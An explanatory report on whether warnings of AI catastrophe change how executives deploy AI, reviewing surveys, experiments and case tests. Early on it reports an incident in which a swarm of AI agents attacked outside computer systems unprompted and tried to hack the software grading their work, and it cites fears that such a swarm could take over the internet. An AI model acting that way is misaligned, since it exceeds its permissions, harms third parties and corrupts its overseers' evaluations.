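# Do warnings of AI catastrophe change how executives deploy AI?

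## What would show that an argument changed a deployment decision?

Well before most business leaders paid attention, researchers and philosophers argued that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, end human control over events, or cause human extinction. Since 2023 many chief executives have repeated these arguments, including the heads of companies that build the most capable systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed within hours, as the blogger Trent noted in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), but their companies have continued to build AI.

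Deployment behavior means a company's decisions about whether and when to release or use an AI system, who gets access to it, and what safeguards to apply. Whether warnings of catastrophe change these decisions is a question of cause and effect, so collecting executives' statements, however alarming, can't settle it.

### The arguments and the executives who hear them

One family of arguments concerns loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause such scenarios. By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was citing an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including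 those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the software that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet. Arguments about misuse concern people who want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, which an AI system could provide while following instructions. Arguments about racing explain why developers might not deal with either danger in time. A company that spends extra months on testing falls behind one that doesn't, so competition pushes all of them to put speed ahead of safety work.

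California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" well below human extinction. The term covers a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An executive can therefore comply with the law without having considered extinction.

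Executives who hear these arguments make very different decisions depending on where they work. Those at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide which systems to build, while those at companies that adopt AI decide which to use. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* similarly distinguishes the "provider", who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the "deployer", who uses one under its own authority. There are few frontier developers, partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

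Adopting companies are far more numerous, and their use of AI is growing quickly. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American companies with 250 or more employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August. These companies decide how to use a model but not how it is trained. In the paper's example, a hospital might use an image-recognition model to diagnose skin cancer while a retailer uses the same model to process returned stock.

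If the head of a hospital comes to believe that AI could escape human control, it's not obvious what the hospital should do. Canceling its AI skin-cancer tool wouldn't affect the training of the next frontier model. So if a company that only uses AI carries on as before, that is weak evidence of whether its leaders accepted the argument. The same lack of change would be much more informative at a frontier developer, where the chief executive can hold a model back or give it only to selected users.

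### From hearing to doing

An argument usually changes an executive's decision in several steps. The first is exposure, which means hearing, reading or discussing the argument, whether or not the executive accepts it. The executive then has to believe the argument, or at least give it some weight. Belief may lead to a public statement, the statement to a written policy, and the policy to different practice. A chief executive can skip steps, for example by delaying a product without announcing anything. But it is useful to separate the steps because any of them can happen without leading to the next.

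People can hear an argument without being persuaded by it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people in March 2026, before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. The survey covered only 89 people, who had chosen to attend, and it did not single out executives. Still, the leaders of frontier developers have presumably heard the arguments many times, which makes them seem more like the experts than the newcomers in that respect.

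Belief doesn't always lead to a public statement either. Trent reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned shortly before Amodei's essay appeared and said that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Outsiders learned of those colleagues' fears from an employee who was leaving. Company documents are a poor guide to what people inside think. Saeri and colleagues read the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 85% of the developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The sample excluded several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. The researchers warn against treating disclosure of a risk as evidence that a company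 recognizes it, or silence as evidence that it doesn't, because a company may manage a risk quietly to protect a competitive advantage or disclose one as a symbolic gesture. Similarly, a Yale survey on whether AI could destroy humanity recorded what chief executives were willing to say.

Readers could not infer Anthropic's policy from the title of Amodei's September essay, because he called for more than he committed the company to do. His main demand was that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models. He made a narrower commitment for Anthropic alone, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees so that they could check the company's safety practices and report incidents. The slowing depended on other companies and on governments. There is a serious argument for that arrangement, since a developer that holds back alone may hand the lead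 to a less careful rival.

Scholars have studied the last break, between policy and practice, the longest. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, finds that principles are converging on fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency, while organizations struggle to apply them in daily work.

### Decoupling

Sociologists call this last gap decoupling, and the classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). It distinguishes an organization's day-to-day work from its formal structure, which consists of its offices, positions and programs, and the goals and policies that tie them together. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organizations adopt such structures because law, public opinion and the professions expect them to, rather than because the structures help to coordinate the work, as was usually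 assumed. Having these structures brings legitimacy, and with it money and better odds of survival, whether or not they improve the work.

The structure an organization is expected to have can make it less efficient. Enforcing its formal rules to the letter would slow it down, but openly dropping them would lose it support, so it keeps the rules and lets actual work depart from them. Managers leave goals vague, hand the activity to professionals, and keep inspection to a minimum. Hospitals, in one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, treat patients but avoid looking too closely at how many they cure. Meyer and Rowan also include safety departments among the units to which organizations assign a value taken from the outside world, whether or not those units contribute measurably to output.

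Decoupling might also happen in AI companies. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025. These are plans for testing models for severe dangers and for responding to what the tests find. A company might publish one because its leaders fear a catastrophe or because serious AI companies are now expected to have one, and the document would look much the same in either case. Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupling to be common where outsiders find results hard to judge, and it is very hard to judge whether a policy has prevented a catastrophe that has never happened.

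In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupling depends on people's confidence that everyone else is acting in good faith, so a company can have a sincere safety team and still have a decoupled safety policy. A company can also follow its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics workers in technology companies, distinguishes policies that people ignore from policies that they follow but that have little connection to the intended outcome. For example, a developer could run every test in its plan and learn little if the tests were bad at detecting the danger.

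### Why a correlation proves little

Even with a record of actual releases, a researcher could be badly misled by comparing companies whose leaders had heard the arguments with companies whose leaders hadn't. An invented example shows how this could happen.

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 are already cautious for their own reasons. Cautious leaders are more likely to attend talks about AI risk, so the leaders of 40 of the cautious companies hear the argument, compared with the leaders of 10 of the others. In this example the argument has no effect, so a cautious company has a 50% chance of delaying a given release and any other company has a 10% chance, whether or not its leaders heard the argument.

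| | Cautious companies that delay | Other companies that delay | All that delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders heard the argument (50 companies) | 20 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Leaders did not hear it (50 companies) | 5 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 9 of 50 (18%) |

The companies that heard the argument delay more than twice as often as those that didn't, even though the argument had no effect. A researcher who knew in advance which companies were cautious could compare companies of the same type and see that hearers and non-hearers delay at the same rate. But outsiders can't observe prior caution. Researchers can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide which companies hear the argument. On average, 25 cautious companies would then land in each half, and about 15 companies in each half (30%) would delay.

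Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company had a reputation for some responsible practice. If Anthropic is both more worried and more careful than its competitors, the worry may have caused the care, or the company may have attracted people who were already worried and careful.

### The missing experiment

A randomized experiment would settle much of this question, but nobody appears to have run one. Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026, which were not exhaustive, found no study that randomly exposes executives to arguments about catastrophic AI risk and then records what they deploy. It's hard to see how such a study could work for frontier developers even in principle, because there are only a handful of chief executives to randomize and all of them heard the arguments long ago.

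The closest experiment tested arguments about algorithmic bias rather than catastrophe. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked American adults with management experience to decide, in short case studies, whether a company should adopt AI for hiring or lending. In one study of about 500 people, a random third read an op-ed that presented bias in AI as inescapable, another third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace, and the rest read nothing. The op-ed on inescapable bias lowered recommendations to adopt by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a manager from the median to roughly the 39th percentile. The op-ed in favor of algorithms raised them by 0.19 standard deviations.

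So arguments can change managers' choices, at least in hypothetical cases. Managers who read about inescapable bias thought lawsuits and bad publicity more likely, which seems to be why they turned against the AI. Yet in the research that supplied the figures for these cases, the algorithms produced smaller disparities than the processes they would replace. The experimenters showed that comparison to a random third of participants, let another third click to see it, and did not mention it to the rest. An argument can therefore change a decision without achieving what the people making the argument wanted. The evidence is also limited because the topic was bias rather than catastrophe, and only about half the participants said they worked, or might work, in roles that involve such decisions.

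Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, ran a larger experiment that varied what more than a thousand American managers read about regulation. Every version of the material made managers attach more importance to safety and plan to use AI in fewer business processes. The experiment measured intentions, not behavior, as the researchers acknowledged in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*. Two other experiments address the question indirectly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of several warnings or a neutral news article, and examined their reactions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had online participants play rival companies in a technology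 race under different levels of risk. It recorded choices, but they were moves in a game, and the players were not executives.

### Four tests for real cases

Without the experiment, we can only examine particular decisions and ask how well they fit the claim that an argument caused them. The most useful questions are whether the change followed exposure to the argument, whether it required a significant sacrifice, whether it lasted under pressure, and whether something else could explain it. Amodei's call for a slowdown is a convenient test case.

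A decision made before an executive encountered an argument cannot have resulted from it, but a decision made afterward is only weak evidence that the argument mattered. Amodei has worked on AI risk since 2016, and in January 2026 *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) set out to map the dangers of powerful AI. Amodei's call to slow down came eight months later. Since he had known the argument for ten years, it makes more sense to ask what was new just before the change. Amodei points to drastically faster AI progress from around the summer of 2026, as AI systems took on more of the work of building their successors, and to the OpenAI incident. On this account, events prompted the change, but the argument may still have mattered because it shaped how he interpreted them. Amodei concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, and an executive who had never taken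 loss of control seriously probably would have dismissed it.

An action is stronger evidence than talk when a company gives up revenue, time or competitive position to take it, because few companies do that for show. A delay that one company takes alone therefore counts for more than a call for everyone to slow down together. Amodei recommends a coordinated strategy and says it would give developers time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial advantage. In the November essay he adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. That would be strong evidence if it holds up, but each decision needs to be checked separately, with a particular release, a date and some estimate of the loss.

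Promises are easiest to make when nothing is at stake, so the better test is how a company acts when a competitor releases a stronger model, or when its own next model crosses a threshold set in its policy. Anthropic followed through on its September commitment, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is some evidence that its policy affects its practice, because organizations where the two are decoupled keep inspectors out. But two months is too short to learn what happens when an evaluator's finding conflicts with a planned launch.

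Rival explanations are the hardest to rule out because there are so many. A company may hold back a model because a law requires it, its lawyers are worried, it is short of computing power, or a test came out badly. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The test results are the obvious cause, though someone had to take the danger seriously enough to run the tests. Publicity is another possible motive, and Trent describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. The most persuasive case would be a company holding back a model when its other motives all favored release, with customers waiting, no law in the way and a rival close behind.

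## What do executives say about AI catastrophe, and what do they report doing?

Surveys can't show why a particular company held back a particular model, but they reach far more executives than any set of case studies. They also record what executives say they believe and what they say their companies are doing, which are two of the steps between hearing an argument and acting on it. But few surveys of executives include questions about extinction. The best-known poll that did is more than three years old, and the main surveys from 2026 are about risks to the respondent's own business.

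### The Yale poll of June 2023

In June 2023, 119 chief executives answered a poll about AI at an online summit held by the institute of Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale. Egan reported the results for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, another 8% said within five, and 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried." The respondents included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, along with leaders of pharmaceutical, media and manufacturing companies.

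The findings, which Sonnenfeld called "pretty dark and alarming", are hard to interpret because of how the answers were worded. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both agree that AI "could potentially" destroy humanity. The reassuring answer combines a very strong claim (this could never happen) with a feeling (not being worried). As Egan describes the options, someone who expected the danger in thirty years had no suitable answer.

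Press coverage then made the result sound stronger. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) presented a judgment about what AI could do as a fear. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reported that 42% "expected it might" happen, though they had only agreed that it was possible. An executive might reasonably plan around a catastrophe they expect but not around one they only think is possible.

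On another question in the poll, the two accounts also disagree about whether most of the chief executives took talk of AI catastrophe seriously. According to Egan, 42% said the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated and 58% said it was not. According to Chief Executive, 42% said AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% said it could not.

Egan's version seems more likely. Both outlets report that the poll also asked whether the opportunity of AI was "overstated", so a matching question about catastrophe would make sense. Someone summarizing the results could easily have mistaken "yes, it is overstated" for "yes, it could be catastrophic". Or Chief Executive may have described the extinction question twice, since the percentages are the same. Without a published questionnaire, outsiders can't confirm which version is right.

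If Egan's version is correct and everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of the chief executives said both that the potential catastrophe was not overstated and that they weren't worried about AI destroying humanity. These answers are compatible because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, as it does in California's law. Some respondents may have had mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks in mind.

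The margin of error on the 42% figure would be about 9 percentage points if the 119 respondents were a random sample of chief executives, but they came from an invitation-only summit. According to *Chief Executive*, more than 250 leaders from business, media, government, academia and entertainment attended. Nobody outside the institute can tell how the chief executives who answered differed from those who didn't or who weren't invited. Some respondents may also have been reacting to the news, because only weeks earlier Sam Altman, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and executives from Google and Microsoft had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

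The poll shows that dozens of people running large companies said AI could destroy humanity within a decade. It also shows that people can hold this view and still be enthusiastic about the technology. Egan reports that 87% of the chief executives rejected the idea that the opportunity of AI was overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% must have rejected that idea and also said that AI could destroy humanity. Chief Executive describes one leader after another giving examples of how their companies already used AI, and Doug McMillon of Walmart said it often felt as if they were "only limited by our imaginations".

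Yale does not appear to have published a later poll that repeats the question, so it is unclear whether the 42% rose or fell as AI improved. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024), a long account of the summit held a year after the original poll, does not mention extinction. It quotes chief executives on a robot that makes tortilla chips at Chipotle, shorter checkout times at Kroger and a voice assistant at Bank of America. The dangers that speakers raised were mainly insecure infrastructure, misuse of data, energy demand and the cost of complying with regulations. An article about adoption would probably leave out extinction anyway, so the omission doesn't show that the executives had stopped worrying about it.

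### What executives mean by AI risk in 2026

Four larger surveys give a better picture of executives' concerns going into and during 2026. The Conference Board, a research organization with corporate members, conducted the first, which Tonello describes in *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026*. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed American chief executives for a report that Lichtenberg covered in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (2026). Deloitte, another large consulting firm, surveyed chief financial officers for *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly* (2026). IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed executives in charge of AI, and EconoTimes summarized the results in *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026).

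| Survey | Who answered | When | What the sponsor has to gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference Board | 1,732 senior executives worldwide, including 771 chief executives | October–November 2025 | Provides research and benchmarks to companies |
| KPMG | 400 chief executives of large US companies | Published October 2026 | Sells advice on AI and cybersecurity |
| Deloitte | 200 North American finance chiefs at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | May–June 2026 | Sells advice on AI governance |
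| IBM and Oxford Economics | 1,667 executives responsible for AI, across 33 geographies and 20 industries | April–June 2026 | IBM sells AI systems and consulting |

The Conference Board asked executives and board members what would harm their business in the coming year, so their answers don't show fear of catastrophe. Chief executives named AI more often than any other societal, demographic or technological risk for 2026, ahead of political polarization and climate disruption. The share was 30.3% among chief executives, 37.8% among senior executives more broadly and 39.2% among board members. Tonello attributes the answers to uneven returns on investment, skills shortages, changing regulation and the difficulty of managing data, and adds that they do not reflect reduced confidence in AI's strategic value. If so, many of the executives who called AI a risk were worried about adopting it badly.

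The difference between the 30.3% and Yale's 42% therefore doesn't show that fear of AI declined. A chief executive could believe that AI will probably kill everyone by 2035 and still name political polarization as the bigger threat to next year's sales.

KPMG's respondents were most concerned about cybersecurity. Lichtenberg reports that 85% expected cybercrime and weak cybersecurity to affect their organization's prosperity over the next three years, a higher share than for inflation, geopolitics or the pace of technological change. When explaining why they were spending more on cybersecurity, 78% cited AI-powered attacks that trick employees or target particular victims, 76% cited malicious software or phishing made with AI, and 73% cited the risks to data and privacy from their own AI agents.

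Of executives' ordinary worries, cyberattacks come closest to the catastrophic arguments, because a large AI-assisted cyberattack is one of the misuse scenarios that researchers warn about. But the executives' concern is narrower. A company can reduce its exposure to phishing by training staff and buying better software, and neither step affects whether an AI system escapes human control. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the result. Its American chief executive, Tim Walsh, told Lichtenberg that old and insecure systems were "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm. That interest may have influenced which questions KPMG asked and which results it promoted, though it is no reason to think the answers are false.

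In Deloitte's survey of finance chiefs, 46% named uncertain or opaque costs as their biggest concern about AI within the company. Their leading external concern was litigation over the use of protected or private content (43%), followed by cybersecurity (41%) and complex regulation (36%).

None of the headline results from these four surveys concerns extinction or the permanent loss of human control. We can't infer that executives reject the arguments about those risks, because people rarely volunteer opinions on topics that aren't in a questionnaire. Consulting firms have good reason to ask about problems they can help solve rather than about human extinction. The surveys do show that an executive who calls AI a major risk in 2026 probably means a data breach, a lawsuit or a disappointing investment.

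### What they report doing

Executives mostly report using more AI. In Deloitte's survey, 93% of finance chiefs said their organizations used it across key operations. In early 2024, 66% of finance chiefs had told Deloitte that their companies were only experimenting with generative AI or reading and talking about it. The two questions differ, so the numbers don't measure a precise rate of growth, but use has clearly grown.

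These companies are also investing in AI before they have proof that it pays off. *CEOs keep spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that nearly four in five respondents said AI would remain a top investment priority over the next three years, while only 9% said that current models had transformed their organization. Walsh said this was because companies must first clean up their data and redesign old processes. Executives are evidently able to act on an uncertain forecast about AI, in this case that it will help their business.

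In the KPMG survey, 48% of chief executives also planned to increase cybersecurity investment over the next three years, the highest share for any risk. This is the clearest case in these surveys of a stated worry leading to a stated action. The conditions for acting were unusually favorable because the threat is familiar, the victim would be the executive's own company, and there are many products to buy. None of these conditions holds for an executive who worries about losing control of AI.

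Risk concerns slow AI down inside companies. EconoTimes reports that 75% of respondents in the IBM survey said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. "AI-driven action" could mean anything from launching a new system to letting an existing one approve refunds, and a delay might last an afternoon or a year. The reasons might include privacy law, a security review or a slow committee. The figure shows that large companies have procedures that can hold AI back, but not that fear of catastrophe ever triggers them.

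IBM itself interprets the results with more emphasis on the harm of hesitating, warning that companies can leave money and staff tied up in weak projects while promising ones struggle to grow. Among the companies that IBM classed as getting the most from AI, 96% said they stopped or cut back initiatives that failed to deliver, compared with 46% of the others. So executives do shut down AI projects, and they readily say it is because of poor results. IBM sells AI, so it has little reason to ask whether some successful projects should be stopped too.

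Another obstacle is that executives may lack the authority to act on a warning. IBM surveyed executives responsible for some aspect of AI, and only 18% of them had full control over AI investment decisions. In Deloitte's survey, 51% of finance chiefs named a lack of governance authority as one of the biggest challenges in overseeing AI. In most companies, a head of AI who became convinced that a system was dangerous would still have to persuade someone else before anything changed. An experiment that measured only individual executives' opinions would miss this obstacle.

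The most common challenge in the Deloitte survey, cited by 59%, was balancing business pressure to deploy AI quickly against the need to manage its risks. Yet 96% of the finance chiefs surveyed were somewhat or very confident in their company's AI governance framework, according to Deloitte's press release, even though 43% named insufficient visibility into AI tools and their use as a major challenge. It's hard to see how a company can govern tools it doesn't know it has, so the 96% probably reflects how executives like to describe their companies more than how well the rules work.

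Deloitte's next survey asked, in effect, how quickly a company could stop using AI if it had to. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most companies would need at least several working days to halt their use of AI after spending on it went over budget. CPA Practice Advisor had covered the findings by late October in *CFOs Cite AI Cost-Governance Gaps in Survey* (2026).

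An executive's willingness to stop an AI system matters little if the company can't carry out the decision. In a fast-moving incident, several business days could be far too long. But a budget overrun is not an emergency, and a company might cut off a system within minutes if it were leaking customers' data. The result suggests that many companies haven't built or practiced a quick way to stop. Timing companies during an unannounced drill would be more informative.

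All of these are self-reports, and respondents have reasons to make their companies sound both ambitious and well run, so the percentages about risk should be read with caution. Walsh himself said this of KPMG's numbers on jobs. When Lichtenberg asked him how more chief executives could be planning job cuts while more were also hiring and retraining, he replied, "You've got to discount the percentages", though he agreed with the general direction.

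### Awareness without action: the case of quantum computing

No survey measures how many executives believe in catastrophic AI risk and then act on it, but KPMG asked chief executives about both awareness and plans for another technical danger, quantum computing. A powerful enough quantum computer, which would use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster, could break much of the encryption that companies use to protect their data. Lichtenberg reports that 62% of the chief executives were aware of this risk but did not yet treat it as a priority, and only 4% had plans in place to address it. If all 400 answered, those shares represent about 248 and 16 executives.

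The gap is striking because the quantum threat to encryption should be easier for companies to act on than AI catastrophe. Replacement encryption methods already exist, and a company can adopt them without waiting for its competitors. Doing so mainly benefits that company, because its own data becomes safer. Companies that use AI have no comparable fix for catastrophe to install, and a frontier developer shares the benefits of its caution with others. Since awareness of the quantum threat so rarely produces a plan, we should not expect awareness of AI catastrophe to produce one automatically.

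The comparison has limits. Some of the 62% may have reasonably judged that the threat was years away and that other security work was more urgent. Executives can also be aware of a risk without being convinced that it could kill everyone, and those who were convinced might be much more motivated to act. The quantum figures measure the effect of knowing about a danger to a company's data, and fear for one's own life could affect behavior differently.

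Although only 4% had plans, 34% said that quantum attacks on encryption were driving some of their cybersecurity investment. Another 20% were raising spending to comply with US executive orders that require a move to new encryption by 2030 or 2031. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether spending counts as action. A written plan is a stricter test, because a company can easily attribute part of an existing security budget to a new threat.

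The executives in that 20% were acting because of a government deadline, and may or may not have had strong views on quantum computing. For anyone who wants executives to take AI catastrophe seriously, this is modest evidence that a legal deadline can move companies that awareness alone has not.

### What AI researchers say when asked

Researchers understand the technology better than most executives do, and some of them work for the companies whose decisions matter most. In October 2023, the best-known survey of their views, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, drew 2,778 responses from people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its most famous result was a median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines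 in early 2024 reported this as the chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

Scientific American's article argued that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. Grace responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, arguing that people had underestimated how robust the method was because of misunderstandings and, sometimes, because it had been described too briefly. By then Grace had run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 results were not yet out. Even if the sample was representative, expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilization, so the 5% is better evidence of how seriously researchers took the danger in 2023 than of how large the danger was.

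Researchers gave a very different impression when they could answer in their own words. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes how a London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threat was not the researchers' main preoccupation.

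The two results can both be right. A researcher may think there's a 5% chance of extinction and still name disinformation as the biggest worry, because it is already happening. Researchers in Grace's survey were asked to estimate the probability of disaster, whereas the London team waited to see who would bring it up. The surveys of executives differ in much the same way. Yale asked chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity, and 42% said it could. The Conference Board asked executives what might hurt their business, and they named skills, regulation and returns. Much of the apparent shift from fear in 2023 to practical concerns in 2026 may come from differences in the questions.

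A better poll would ask about specific outcomes and let people express degrees of belief. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, did something like this with a panel of forecasters between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), explains that the questions covered harms of different sizes caused directly by AI, financial losses from cybercrime, and the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. For many questions, forecasters also considered particular scenarios for AI progress, which helps separate the risk due to rapid progress from the risk that would exist anyway. Asking chief executives such questions, along with what their companies would do in each scenario, would produce far more useful answers than Yale's poll did.

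Researchers' views on the pace of development bear more directly on deployment than how likely they think catastrophe is. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human) was inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. The survey team wrote that a few powerful people were drowning out a wide range of views in the field. More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026).

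It's hard to know how well that majority represents researchers in general, because the figure comes from a news report, not a published questionnaire and sample. "Slowing or stopping" also covers both people who want a few months of extra testing and people who want to end the work altogether, and the two groups would ask very different things of an executive.

Sandle's headline mentions self-improving systems, which are largely absent from the executive surveys but prominent in discussions among researchers. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They describe a widespread expectation that AI will automate AI research, with each improvement helping to produce the next. The same prospect led 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies to sign *Pacing the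 Frontier* (2026), which asks for the means to slow development deliberately. A retailer's chief financial officer might care about self-improving AI mainly because it could make software better and cheaper, while the head of a frontier developer already has to decide whether to let AI systems build their successors.

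## Do the arguments change the minds of people who hear them?

A chief executive who told Yale that AI could destroy humanity may have been persuaded by an argument or may have thought so for years. Asking people their views before and after they hear an argument comes closer to isolating its effect. Researchers don't appear to have done this with executives, but they have with members of the public, AI researchers and skilled forecasters, and the results are fairly consistent about who changes their mind.

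### What one talk can do

At the Harvard event of March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

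Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same questions before and after. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies carry on largely without outside interference. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

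Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 a lower one. Those who knew less about the subject changed their answers more, as shown in the table, which leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
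| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with better-informed people. A more likely explanation is that people who already know an argument have taken it into account, so hearing it again gives them little reason to change their estimate. The drop among experts is very weak evidence because it comes from two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time.

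The study had no control group, so it's hard to say how much of the rise the argument itself caused. After an hour with a speaker who believes AI will probably kill everyone, some people may have felt they ought to report a higher number, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second survey, the results from the 89 who answered both would overstate how persuasive the talk was. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might say they had known only "a little", which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts. Drawing lots for seats and surveying the people who missed out would have dealt with several of these problems.

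Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in the result. The paper discloses most of its weaknesses, the biggest of which is self-selection. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in Grace's survey. Executives at a productivity conference might react very differently.

The study also didn't measure any action. Its closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed, and 96% agreed afterward, but they didn't have to do or give up anything to agree.

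### Do experts worry because they know more?

If hearing the arguments makes people worry, the people who know them best should tend to worry most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looked for this pattern among people who work on AI. Its author, Severin Field, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

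Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

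Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned about the risks. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

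Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the causation could easily run the other way. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, while someone who hears the basic case and finds it silly probably won't learn the vocabulary. That person would appear in the data as unfamiliar and unconcerned, even though they had heard the argument and weren't persuaded.

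A person's job could also explain both their familiarity with AI safety terms and their concern about catastrophe. Safety researchers learn the terms at work, and few people take that job unless they are already worried about the danger. When asked how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. There were only about ten safety researchers, but a group that extreme could produce much of the correlation by itself. Most of them came from the fellowship program where Field ran the survey.

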